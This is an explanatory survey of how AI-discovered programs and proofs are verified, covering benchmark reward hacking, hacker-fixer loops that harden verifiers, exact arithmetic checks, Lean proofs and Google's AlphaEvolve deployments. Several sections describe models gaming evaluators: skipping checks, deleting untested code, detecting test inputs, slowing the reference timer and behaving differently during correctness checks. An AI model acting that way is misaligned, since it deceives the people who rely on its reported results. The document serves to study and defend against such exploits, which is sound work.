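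One of GSO's examples shows why random tests can miss an error. Selecting rows from a table is much faster if the rows are consecutive, and the expert's program checked every row number to see whether they were. Claude Sonnet 4.5's program checked only the first, middle and last. For the rows 0, 1, 2, 7, 4, those three numbers are the same as in a consecutive list, so the program returned row 3 instead of row 7. If a test puts 1,000 rows in random order, all three numbers will match by chance about one time in a billion. More random tests would therefore be nearly useless, but a test that takes an ordered list and swaps two rows other than those three would find the error immediately.

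In another case, an agent made Pydantic, a library for checking data, faster by deleting the code that let users save certain objects to a file. The tests didn't cover saving, so the change passed.

In a third, less clear case, GPT-5 sped up NumPy's exponential function for 16-bit numbers by storing the answers for all 65,536 possible inputs in a table. GSO classified this as a hack because the program replaced the public function and sped up only the case that some tests measured. Someone who works mainly with 16-bit numbers might still want this speedup. GSO acknowledges that it can be surprisingly unclear what counts as reward hacking.

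### What KernelBench v0.1 repaired

The Scaling Intelligence Lab revised KernelBench's tasks as well as its advice to users. To reduce the effect of launch overhead, it resized the tasks consisting of single operations or short sequences of operations so that each would take between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an H100. Square matrix multiplication, for example, went from 0.347 to 3.81 milliseconds.

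The lab also changed tasks whose steps canceled each other out, including those that took the softmax of a single number. Other tasks used networks that kept a state from one run to the next, so an earlier run could affect a later result. These networks now receive their state as an input and return the new state. The lab replaced only the tasks it could not repair.

Finally, the lab added a function that draws test inputs from several distributions, including numbers between −1 and 1, only positive numbers, and mostly small numbers with a few very large ones. Users have to turn it on.

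A later exploit shows that these repairs were incomplete. The ReLU kernel detected an input that takes at least 3.8 milliseconds to process on an H100. The original ReLU task took 0.013 milliseconds, so the kernel must have run on an enlarged version. The larger size made the timing more meaningful, but the inputs were still all positive. Drawing inputs between −1 and 1 would have exposed the exploit.

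### Google Cloud's advice to AlphaEvolve users

Customers of AlphaEvolve write their own evaluators. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* advises them to divide the tests into three tiers:

1. **Validation.** Does the code run, and is it safe and permitted to run?
2. **Verification.** Does it give correct results and respect the constraints?
3. **Evaluation.** How well does it perform?

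A program that fails validation should get a very low score, such as −10,000, so that the search ignores it. For verification, Google Cloud recommends partial credit. A program that passes four of five tests might get 0.8, to signal to the search that the program is close to correct.

Partial credit can make a search faster, but it can also let an incorrect program outrank a correct one. If the evaluator multiplied the share of tests passed by the speedup, an incorrect program that passed four of five tests and ran ten times as fast would score 8, while a correct program with a speedup of 3 would score 3. Partial credit is safe only if no incorrect program can outrank a correct one in the final ranking.

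Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns of a similar problem with penalties. If the score is the performance minus a penalty for breaking a constraint, the search may break the constraint whenever doing so raises performance by more than the penalty. A larger penalty helps, but no fixed penalty is large enough for every false score. If a broken timer reports a speedup of 50,000, subtracting 10,000 still leaves the exploit with a score of 40,000, far ahead of valid programs. The evaluator has to replace the score with −10,000 instead.

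The same guidance recommends that the evaluator forbid functions that give access to the surrounding system, confirm that the code outside the editable blocks is unchanged, and run each program twice on the same input. It also recommends flagging programs that finish within microseconds, because they may contain stored answers, and keeping the scoring code in a separate file that the LLM can't see.

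Google Cloud also recommends using fixed random seeds during the search so that every candidate faces the same test. A long search can adapt to the inputs those seeds produce, so the guidance also recommends testing the winners on held-out data afterward.

If a search keeps producing solutions that break a constraint, Google Cloud suggests stating in the task description that such solutions are invalid. An experiment by Hari and colleagues suggests that instructions alone are unreliable. When they told GPT-5-mini not to rely on PyTorch and not to game the benchmark, PyTorch-only programs in one version of their system fell from 345 to 51, but other exploits rose from 50 to 95. They ran each prompt only once, so part of the change may be chance, but a detector was clearly still needed.

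### Hacker-fixer loops

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, use language models to find and repair flaws before a search can exploit them. Each round has three steps:

1. A "hacker" tries to get a high score without doing the task. It has up to three attempts.
2. A "fixer" studies the successful exploit and changes the verifier to reject it.
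3. A "solver" does the task legitimately. If the changed verifier rejects the solution, the system discards the change and shows the fixer what went wrong.

In the next round, the hacker attacks the repaired verifier. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or the system reaches its limit on rounds. The hacker can read the verifier's code, which helps a fairly weak model find flaws that a stronger one might find without the code. Fixers working on different tasks also share repairs that apply to all of them.

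Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as both the hacker and the fixer, then tested the repaired verifiers against two stronger models that could not read the code. They did this for KernelBench and Terminal Bench, a collection of tasks, such as configuring a server, that an agent carries out by typing commands.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **KernelBench** | | |
| Successful attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
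| Successful attacks, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
| Attacks based on published exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 0% |
| Legitimate solutions accepted, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 98% |
| **Terminal Bench** | | |
| Successful attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |
| Attacks based on published exploits, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 39% |
| Legitimate solutions accepted, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 65% |

KernelBench is easier to protect because its single-operation tasks share a verifier, so a repair found on one task can protect the others. The test used the matrix multiplication task, whose final verifier contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from matrix multiplication itself.

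Terminal Bench tasks differ much more, and some can't be repaired by changing the verifier. One requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the test environment, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so the verifier can't check whether the agent did the overwriting.

The Terminal Bench repairs also made the verifier reject more legitimate solutions. In one task, the agent had to repair a program that fits a statistical model. The fixer added a comparison with the reference program's intermediate calculations, which stopped agents from faking success. The comparison also rejected solutions that used a slightly different but reasonable formula.

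The KernelBench experiment had a more serious problem of this kind. To save effort, Zhong and colleagues used the reference program as the solver instead of an LLM. The reference never uses PyTorch's standard function for loading custom kernels, so the fixer could block that function without failing the check. The final verifier stopped every attack, but it also rejected every legitimate kernel from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers then showed the fixer one of the rejected kernels and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. This raised acceptance to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Claude, and successful attacks stayed at 0%.

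### When the attacker can read the verifier

In October 2026, several of the same researchers published a stronger version of the loop in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The new version first moves the verifier to a separate environment that the agent can't change. It then accepts a repair only if a review finds that the repair hasn't changed the task, all the stored legitimate solutions still pass, and an LLM can solve the task from scratch.

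The last check found errors that the others missed. In one task, a repair accepted all 11 stored solutions but would not have copied a file that a new solution needed. The LLM solver's attempt failed, and the fixer corrected the repair.

These checks matter because an overly strict verifier can look more secure while rejecting legitimate solutions. On Terminal Bench, a loop without any of the checks produced a verifier that accepted 71% of Claude Opus 5's legitimate attempts, compared with 91% for the full system. When Opus 5 could read the verifier's code, its attacks succeeded slightly less often against the verifier built without the checks (58%) than against the full system's (63%).

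For KernelBench, Zeng and colleagues tested 53 tasks with three models. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attacker | Can't read the code: before | After | Can read the code: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 86% | 0% | 96% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93% | 0% | 98% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 2% | 64% | 44% |

Moving the verifier and the timer out of reach provided most of the protection against attackers that couldn't read the code. That step alone lowered their success rate to between 0% and 3%. The rounds of attack and repair mainly helped against attackers that could read the code, but only to a limited extent. With three attempts per task, these attackers still succeeded at least once on 75% to 91% of the tasks.

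One task, computing averages along one dimension of a large array, shows how a repair can lead to the next exploit. The early attacks altered or copied the reference's saved answers. After the fixer blocked these, the hacker returned correct outputs during the correctness check and worthless ones during timing. The fixer made the verifier check the timed outputs too, so the hacker calculated the answer once and returned it each time. The fixer then supplied new inputs for every run. The loop labeled the task "robust" after three further attacks failed, though all three came from one model, GPT-5.6-Terra.

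### What does 0% show about unknown exploits?

The 0% in Zhong and colleagues' KernelBench test comes from 49 attacks by each model, plus the attacks based on published exploits. If 1% of a model's attacks could still succeed, 49 independent attempts would all fail 61% of the time (0.99⁴⁹), yet a search with 1,000 candidates and the same 1% rate would almost certainly contain an exploit. Even at a true rate of 6%, all 49 attempts would fail about 5% of the time. The candidates in an ordinary search are not all deliberate attacks, so their rate should be lower, but the test was too small to rule out a rate that would matter.

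The definition of success also leaves out smaller exploits. Zhong and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if its reported speedup was at least 12x, and Zeng and colleagues used a threshold of 10x. A false speedup of 5x would count as a failed attack, although it would beat nearly every legitimate kernel in a search.

The attackers in the first study also did not learn from the repaired verifier. Zhong and colleagues collected each model's programs once and scored the same programs against every version of the verifier. They argue that this is fair because the attackers received no feedback and would have written the same programs anyway. A search, however, receives a score for every candidate and can build on one that gets a small false gain.

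Exploits that the test missed appeared in the loop itself. The stronger models' attacks had stopped succeeding by round 8, but the hacker, which could read the code, was still finding new exploits when the experiment ended after round 14. On one task, the hacker twice made the reference program run more slowly, which raised the reported speedup to as much as 93,862x. A model without access to the code never tried this in 49 attacks.

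The protection a repair gives therefore depends partly on whether candidates can learn how the verifier works. KernelBench's original code is public, and coding agents can sometimes read the evaluator's files, as they did in Dwivedula and colleagues' cache experiment. When a search has such access, the 44% to 81% success rates are more relevant than the 0%. A more realistic test would run the whole search against the repaired evaluator, feed the scores back as usual and have people examine the winning candidates. Even if that test found no exploits, some could still exist, and ruling them out would require an exact check or a formal proof.

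## What does an exact check or a proof guarantee?

Many searches use two verifiers. A fast one guides the search but may accept some invalid outputs, and a slow, sound one checks the winning output. The search may waste time exploiting flaws in the fast verifier, but those exploits fail the final check.

### Exact checks for functions and spheres

Georgiev and colleagues tried both kinds of verifier on a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, which describe a function as a mix of waves. If a symmetric function and its transform are both negative at zero, they can't both turn positive for good very close to zero. The product of the points where each turns positive for good is at least some constant *C*, whose exact value is unknown. Every suitable function gives an upper bound on *C*. AlphaEvolve searched for functions built from polynomials, and a function scored better the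 closer its last sign change was to zero.

The fast verifier used floating-point numbers, which computers round to about 16 digits, and the slower one used exact fractions. The following example shows why this matters:

(x − 1)((x − 5)² − 10⁻²⁰).

The last sign change is at x = 5.0000000001. But if a program multiplies out the factor (x − 5)² − 10⁻²⁰, the computer rounds the constant term, 25 − 10⁻²⁰, to 25. The factor then becomes (x − 5)², which touches zero at 5 without crossing it, so the program reports the last sign change at 1 and gives a score that is far too good. Exact fractions avoid this error because they keep the 10⁻²⁰. Many functions in this search touched zero at chosen points, so rounding could cause similar errors there. The best function gave an upper bound of 0.3216, which improved on a published bound of 0.3283 but not on the 0.3102 that other mathematicians had announced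 but not published.

Another problem is to find how many spheres of radius 1 can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the record in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. Its score was the total overlap between spheres, so a valid arrangement scores exactly zero. Rounding makes an exact zero hard to reach, but Georgiev and colleagues found that they could use simple mathematical results to turn an arrangement into an exact one if its total overlap was below about 10⁻²⁰.

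Without such a result, a tiny error doesn't prove that a valid arrangement exists. One way to get an exact check is to use points with whole-number coordinates. Suppose the distance between any two points is at least the distance from the origin to the farthest point. Then in the triangle formed by the origin and any two points, the side between the points is the longest, so the angle at the origin is at least 60 degrees, which is exactly the condition for spheres in those two directions not to overlap.

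One arrangement in three dimensions consists of the 12 points with one coordinate equal to 0 and the other two equal to 1 or −1. Every point has a squared distance of 2 from the origin, and the squared distance between any two points is at least 2. The arrangement is therefore valid, and the proof needs no rounding or tolerance.

### Rounding a logarithm in the safe direction

The usual way to multiply two *n* by *n* matrices takes about *n*³ operations. The exponent ω describes how fast the number of operations grows with *n* under the best possible method. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, August 2026) lowered the upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177.

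They relied on an earlier theorem, which turns the question into a search for numbers that satisfy

E + MΩ ≥ 8 log₂ 7.

The quantities E and M depend on about 7 million adjustable numbers. Any permitted choice of these numbers that satisfies the inequality proves that ω is at most Ω. AlphaEvolve improved the program that searches for such a choice, and this improvement accounted for about 40% of the gain over the old bound. Each version of the program took about five hours to run on one GPU.

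That program used floating-point numbers, so a rounding error could have made an invalid solution appear to satisfy the inequality. To rule this out, Dupont and colleagues converted the solution to fractions and redid the calculation in exact arithmetic. Most logarithms cannot be written as fractions, so they replaced each one with a nearby fraction, chosen so that the change could only make the inequality harder to satisfy.

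On the right of the inequality, the safe side is above the true value. Comparing whole-number powers gives a suitable fraction for log₂ 7:

7²⁶ ≈ 9.39 × 10²¹ and 2⁷³ ≈ 9.44 × 10²¹.

Since 7²⁶ is smaller than 2⁷³, log₂ 7 is less than 73/26. The right side, about 22.4588, is therefore less than 8 × 73/26, or about 22.4615. If the left side reaches 22.4615, the original inequality must hold. Rounding log₂ 7 down to 14/5 would lower the requirement to 22.4, so an invalid solution with 22.43 on the left would pass.

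On the left, M increases with log₂ 5, so that logarithm has to be rounded down. For example, it can be rounded down to 9/4, because 5⁴ = 625 is greater than 2⁹ = 512.

Safe rounding makes the bound slightly worse. The extra 0.0027 on the right requires Ω to rise by 0.0027/M. If E is positive, M is at most about 9.5, so Ω would rise by at least 0.00028, more than the whole improvement of 0.000162. The fraction 73/26 is therefore too crude for the real calculation. A finer one, such as 2.807355, exceeds log₂ 7 by less than one ten-millionth.

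E also depends on some quantities that have no formula. Each is the largest possible entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread, among all distributions with certain fixed totals. Overestimating it is safe because that only lowers E, so an upper bound is enough. To prove one, Dupont and colleagues supply a certificate consisting of a distribution *y* with the right totals and a set of numbers, sums of which should equal the logarithms of *y*'s probabilities. If every sum is within ε of the corresponding logarithm, the largest entropy is at most the entropy of *y* plus 2ε. This bound holds however the program found *y*.

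### When AlphaEvolve sped up its own verifier

In *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2025), the exact check was too slow for the search, so the researchers had AlphaEvolve write a faster one. The problem was to divide a graph's vertices into three or four groups so that as many edges as possible run between groups. The researchers wanted to prove that even coming close to the best division is NP-hard, meaning no fast algorithm can do it unless P = NP.

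Such proofs use gadgets, small graphs that each stand for one equation in a problem already known to be hard. In a good gadget, more edges can run between groups when the equation holds than when it doesn't. To score a gadget exactly, a program has to try every way of dividing its dots into groups. With 19 dots and four groups, there are 4¹⁹, or about 275 billion, ways.

Nagda and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a verifier that could handle as many dots as possible in an average of one second. On the largest gadgets, the best verifiers were about 10,000 times as fast as the simple version. The verifier for dividing dots into four groups gained much of its speed by skipping divisions that could not beat the best one found so far.

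If the verifier skips too much, it can miss the best division for an equation that doesn't hold, which makes the gadget look better than it is. The proof for three groups uses two kinds of graph that are hard to tell apart. In one kind, about 57/62 of the edges can run between groups, and in the other, about 55/62 can. The ratio of these fractions, 55/57 or 96.5%, limits how close a fast algorithm can come to the best division. If a faulty verifier reported 54/62 instead of 55/62, the limit would appear to be 94.7%, and the search would rank that gadget higher.

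The researchers tested each new verifier on artificial graphs and had a separate LLM judge its correctness. Either check alone let incorrect verifiers through, but the researchers read the code and found that the two together were enough. The simple version was too slow to supply the right answers for large graphs, so they used answers from earlier evolved verifiers. If both checks missed an error in one verifier, that error could have become part of the answers used to test later ones.

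The published theorems don't depend on any of these fast verifiers, because Nagda and colleagues checked the final gadgets by trying every division. If the fast verifier needs about a second for the largest gadget, a check 10,000 times slower takes about three hours, which is practical once but not for thousands of candidates. The resulting limit for four groups is 0.987, down from 0.9883. For three groups, their limit improves on earlier gadget proofs but not on the best known limit, 16/17 (about 0.941), which relies on a different method.

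### Proofs that cover every input

In the matrix and gadget problems, researchers used theorems, either existing ones or their own, to derive a general result from one finite object. To guarantee that a program is right for every input, someone must prove a theorem about the program itself. Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, lets a computer check every step of such a proof.

Deep Think's proof for AlphaEvolve's three-dimensional Kakeya sets includes a formula for their size, which Georgiev and colleagues compared with the actual sizes for several primes. For primes *p* that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, one construction has

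p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. With *p* = 5 this gives 53 of the 125 points in the space, and counting the points directly gives the same number. To be certain that the proof was correct, the researchers had another Google DeepMind system, AlphaProof, turn it into a Lean proof.

This last step worked only because the proof, though long, was fairly elementary and Lean's mathematical library already covered everything it needed. The four-dimensional proof used more advanced mathematics, which AlphaProof could not handle. Deep Think's result also gave only an approximate size, so the researchers could not compare it with exact counts. They checked the proofs for four and five dimensions by hand.

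In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-found algorithm for 3-SAT with a Lean proof. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. Trying every combination of values for *n* variables takes 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the running time of every 3-SAT algorithm must grow exponentially with *n*. OpenAI's algorithm refutes the hypothesis because its running time grows more slowly.

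The theorem doesn't make the algorithm useful in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's settings that it tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, so no computer could store such an input. A simpler version in the main text of OpenAI's paper needs even larger inputs before it stops trying every combination.

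Szeider also examined the Lean statement. It correctly expresses the intended result, but its limit on running time is weaker than the one in the paper's main theorem. The weaker limit is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

Anthropic published its own algorithm and Lean proof in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The paper's web page lists the level of human understanding as "some parts". A proof can therefore establish that an algorithm works before people fully understand why.

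### Software that provably doesn't crash

The same month, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in a project with Theorem, a formal verification company. They total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

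The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running software on huge numbers of generated inputs. Each test calls a library through a small program called an entry point. Such testing can find crashes but can't rule them out, whereas a proof can cover every permitted input. While writing the proofs, Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the limits of the guarantee:

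- **Code.** The proofs cover 239 entry points. They say nothing about parts of a library that these entry points never reach.
- **Inputs.** Each input must be smaller than 64 MB.
- **Environment.** The proofs use a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They apply to the compiled program, so a version compiled for another type of processor needs its own proof.
- **Property.** The program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

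The last limit matters most for discovered programs. A compression program that always returned an empty file could satisfy this property, just as GenProg's empty list satisfied a test for sorted output. To rule that out, the specification would also have to require that decompression restores the original data.

### Can a proof show that a GPU kernel is correct?

A kernel has an obvious specification: its output should match the reference implementation's. A proof that the two agree on every input would rule out exploits such as the ReLU kernel that returned negative numbers unchanged. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025) introduced Volta in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* and describe it as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels. Volta is sound, and it is complete for a certain class of kernels. It can handle matrix multiplication, convolution and several forms of attention.

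More recent systems have LLMs write the proofs. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, describe a system that compares a kernel with its PyTorch reference in Lean. A fixed translator first turns the kernel's code into a mathematical description. LARK then works in three steps:

1. It proves that the kernel has no data race, which occurs when one thread writes to a memory location while another reads or writes it.
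2. An LLM divides the description into manageable segments and proves that the division hasn't changed what the kernel does.
3. LLMs prove that the segments together compute the same result as the PyTorch program.

Lean checks the proofs, so a mistake by an LLM makes a proof fail and can't produce a false theorem.

Tests can miss data races. In one example, a matrix multiplication kernel of about 300 lines lacks one instruction that makes threads wait for one another, so a thread may overwrite numbers that another thread still needs. On a particular GPU, the threads may happen to run in a harmless order every time, so the kernel passes every test. LARK rejects the kernel because it finds two threads that can use the same memory location at the same time.

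With the model GLM 5.3, LARK verified kernels written in PTX, a low-level language for Nvidia's GPUs, for 10 of 12 single operations. Claude Opus 5.5 verified all five kernels that combined several operations. LARK also rejected all 42 deliberately faulty versions of verified kernels, including some with a plus sign replaced by a minus sign.

LARK also verified nine of ten kernels from widely used software. The tenth had a data race, but its output was correct because the kernel discarded the number it had read too early, so LARK is not complete. The researchers had to adapt the kernels first, and the proofs apply to the adapted versions, not to the originals. Nine of the ten adapted versions differ from the original in ways that can matter, for example by using 32-bit position numbers where the original uses 64-bit ones.

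Proofs still take a lot of compute. With GLM 5.3, a successful proof for one PTX kernel took an average of 315 million input tokens, and longer programs generally take more to verify. Proving thousands of candidates during a search would be impractical, but proving only the winner could be feasible.

### Proofs that ignore rounding

LARK's proofs treat every number as exact, although a GPU rounds after almost every step. Two formulas that are equal in exact arithmetic can give very different results on a GPU, as these examples with 32-bit numbers show:

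| Calculation | Exact arithmetic | 32-bit floating point |
|---|---|---|
| (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 and (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Variance of 10,000 and 10,001, from the deviations and from the mean of the squares | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0 |
| eˣ/(1 + eˣ) and 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) for x = 100 | equal | undefined and 1 |

A proof in exact arithmetic ignores rounding, so it would accept the variance formula that caused large errors in one of the kernels in KernelBench-Verified. It also can't detect a hidden switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, the most common exploit in SOL-ExecBench, because the switch changes only the rounding. Zhang, Nie and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave rounding and overflow to ordinary tests with a tolerance.

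*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) instead proves that kernels match their references in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. The system was tested on 30 KernelBench tasks. In the paper's comparison with six earlier systems, including Volta, only the new system reasons directly about floating-point numbers. A separate tool, VerCors, checks for data races and memory errors.

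Requiring a kernel's floating-point output to match the reference exactly can be too strict, because it rules out accurate kernels that add numbers in a different order.

Functions such as eˣ cause another difficulty, because the floating-point standard doesn't require hardware to round them in one particular way. Browne and colleagues treat eˣ as an unknown function that the reference and the kernel share. Their proof then holds whatever the function's values are, as long as both programs use the same function. That assumption is reasonable when both run on one GPU and call the same library, but it can fail if the reference runs on a CPU.

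LARK does not prove that a kernel's error always stays below a stated limit. Such a proof would be a useful compromise, because it would allow harmless changes in the order of a sum but still exclude the undefined result in the table.

### What can still be wrong after a proof?

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, but not that the statement means what people think it means. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that in October 2026, about 38 of 290 machine-checked files (13%) that OpenAI had released with its mathematical papers did not state the theorem in the paper. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 papers within a day because of a sign error.

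A formal statement about a program can be true only because no input meets its conditions. If a theorem states that the output is correct for every input that is both longer and shorter than 100 numbers, any program satisfies it. LARK guards against this by proving that its conditions can be met.

*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes the same point about the 3-SAT proof: people still have to check what the formal statement says. Checking the statement is much less work than checking the whole proof. For one release of ten mathematical results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages. The release's own description is "agent-reviewed", so AI agents had done its review up to that point.

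A correct theorem can leave out something important. LARK models a GPU with unlimited memory, and its theorem covers only the part of memory where the output should appear. A kernel could therefore write the right output, overwrite unrelated data elsewhere and still pass. The LARK paper states explicitly that the theorem doesn't rule this out.

Often nobody has written down the missing property. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs that break unwritten rules about how software should work. These bugs rarely cause a crash or any other failure that automatic tools detect, so a proof that a program never crashes doesn't rule them out. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with LLMs, and the simplest worked best. These methods can suggest properties to add to a specification, but they can't show that the specification is complete.

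A proof that a kernel's output is correct doesn't show that the kernel is fast. A kernel that moves its work to a second stream that the timer doesn't measure can still match the reference on every input, so it could have a valid proof and a false speedup. The evaluator has to measure speed separately, with the same precautions as for an unproved kernel.

Finally, the proof checker itself may have a bug. The developers of Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, keep a public list of critical bugs in past versions. Some of these bugs made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. A search that submitted thousands of proofs to a checker with such a bug could exploit it like any other flaw in an evaluator.

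Running several independently written checkers greatly reduces the risk of accepting an invalid proof because of a checker bug, since they are unlikely to share the same bug. Novaknown reports that six checkers accepted Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which has 17.4 million lines of Lean. All six checked the proof against the same formal statement, though, so their agreement doesn't rule out a mistake in that statement.

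An LLM could also try to get a proof accepted by adding an unproved assumption. Lean can list every assumption behind a theorem, and LARK accepts only Lean's standard ones. Browne and colleagues apply the same rule to the proofs their LLM writes. For simpler steps, they use an automatic solver and trust its answer without requiring a proof that Lean can check, so a solver bug could still let an incorrect kernel through.

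## Have programs found this way held up in use?

Google, which developed the AlphaEvolve search system, reports that some have. By May 2025, a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve had been running in Google's data centers for more than a year, and measurements there confirmed the gain that the company's simulator had predicted. For most later deployments, Google has published the size of the gain but little about how it was checked. Tests by other researchers show that a program can lose its advantage when conditions change.

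### Google's first deployments

Google's data centers use a scheduler called Borg to assign jobs to machines. A machine with no free memory can't take another job, so any processors it has left sit idle. AlphaEvolve searched for a formula that ranks the available machines for each new job and leaves fewer resources stranded in this way. The winning formula uses two ratios: *c* is the processing power the job needs divided by what the machine has free, and *m* is the same ratio for memory. Borg picks the machine with the highest value of

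−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free has *c* = *m* = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 4 processors and 80 GB free has *c* = 0.5 and *m* = 0.1, and scores −5.8. Borg picks the first machine, where the job would take half of each free resource. On the second, it would take half the free processors but only a tenth of the free memory, so memory is more likely to be stranded later.

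During the search, the evaluator was a simulator that used past snapshots of Google's workloads. Google then tested the formula on recent workloads not used in the search. The formula can't send a job to a machine that can't run it, because it only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable. It could still have exploited an inaccuracy in the simulator, so the measurements after release are important evidence. Novikov and colleagues report that the formula recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. Their announcement gives no margin of error or explanation of how Google separated the formula's effect from other changes.

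AlphaEvolve also improved a matrix multiplication kernel used to train Gemini, Google's language model. The kernel divides large matrices into blocks, and the best block size depends on the shape of the matrices and on the chip. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that chooses the size. The evaluator timed each candidate on TPUs, Google's AI chips, with input shapes collected from the kernel's users. Half of the shapes guided the search, and the other half was held out for testing. The rule doesn't change the arithmetic, so a bad rule could make the kernel slow but couldn't make it skip part of the multiplication.

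The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule written by experts, and Gemini's training time fell by 1%. The two figures fit together if the kernel took up about 5% of the training time, since

0.053 × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.01.

Google uses the new rule in production, but the announcement doesn't make clear whether the 1% comes from measuring whole training runs or from a calculation like this one.

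The third deployment was a change to an arithmetic circuit in an upcoming TPU. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption, and Google's chip designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. Google gave no figure for the gain. Standard design software found the same simplification at a later stage, so the finished chip would probably have had it without AlphaEvolve.

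### The results reported in 2026

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues announced results from many more fields, including these:

| Where AlphaEvolve was used | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Spanner, Google's database | 20% less data written to storage for each request |
| Compilers | Software takes up nearly 9% less storage |
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
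| Planning power flow in electricity grids | A model finds a workable solution in over 88% of cases, up from 14% |
| Quantum circuits for simulating molecules | Errors 10 times lower |
| Training a model at Klarna, a payments company | Twice the speed |
| Routes at FM Logistic, a warehouse operator | 10.4% more efficient |

The announcement doesn't describe the evaluators or the checks made before release, and it rarely makes clear whether a figure was measured in a test or in use. AlphaEvolve supplied ideas for new compiler strategies, so people may have done part of the work. The announcement also mentions further TPU designs, again without giving the size of the gain.

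Two months later, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, published statements from 16 organizations that had used the system. A few include some detail:

- Coolblue, an online retailer, reduced the error of its 28-day sales forecast by more than 5%. Its evaluator combined accuracy over the first week with accuracy over the full 28 days and penalized forecasts that were too low.
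- Kinaxis, a supply chain company, improved forecasting accuracy by more than 22% and cut running time by more than 90%. These figures come from early tests on benchmark data.
- WPP, an advertising company, reports accuracy gains of 5% to 10%, depending on the use. The May announcement had given only the 10%.
- JetBrains, which makes programming tools, says its engineers still control the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.

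None of the 16 statements mentions the held-out test that Google Cloud recommends.

All of these reports come from Google or customers that Google chose to feature, and companies are less likely to publish failures. Suppose that 100 companies try a tool that has no effect, and their measurements have a random error with a standard deviation of 3%. About five of them will measure a gain of more than 5% by chance. If only those five publish, the tool will seem to work. Noise of this size can't explain a doubled training speed, but a flawed evaluator or a slow baseline could.

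Google's early mathematical results are less prone to this problem, because Google also reported how often AlphaEvolve failed to set a record. AlphaEvolve was tested on more than 50 problems, and it matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

### Kernels on new input shapes

Lange and colleagues used robust-kbench to search for kernels that ran fast on a single input shape, then timed the winning kernels on other shapes. Two simple kernels, one for layer normalization and one for a small network layer followed by ReLU, lost speed. A kernel for a block of the ResNet image-recognition network kept its advantage.

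Suppose a kernel processes up to 1,024 numbers in each pass. A row of 1,024 numbers takes one pass, but a row of 1,025 takes two, which is nearly twice as long. The output is right in both cases, so neither a correctness test nor a formal proof of correctness would reveal the slowdown. KernelBench-Verified wouldn't reveal it either, because its hidden inputs all have the original shape.

Lange and colleagues suggest that the simple kernels had overfitted to the shape used in the search. Three tasks are too few to show whether complex kernels generally transfer better. AlphaEvolve's rule for block sizes was less likely to overfit to one shape, because its search rewarded speed across many shapes.

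Users can also run a specialized kernel only on the shape it was made for and use PyTorch for everything else. Lange and colleagues estimate that optimizing one kernel cost about $5 in LLM fees and took less than two hours on four GPUs, so a separate search for each common shape may be affordable.

### Kernels inside working AI frameworks

*RealisticTritonBench*, published in August 2026, tests kernels in the software where people would use them. Its 31 tasks come from changes that developers made to three open-source AI frameworks: PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang. An LLM agent writes a kernel, which replaces the developers' version. Three kinds of test follow:

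1. Unit tests check the kernel's own output.
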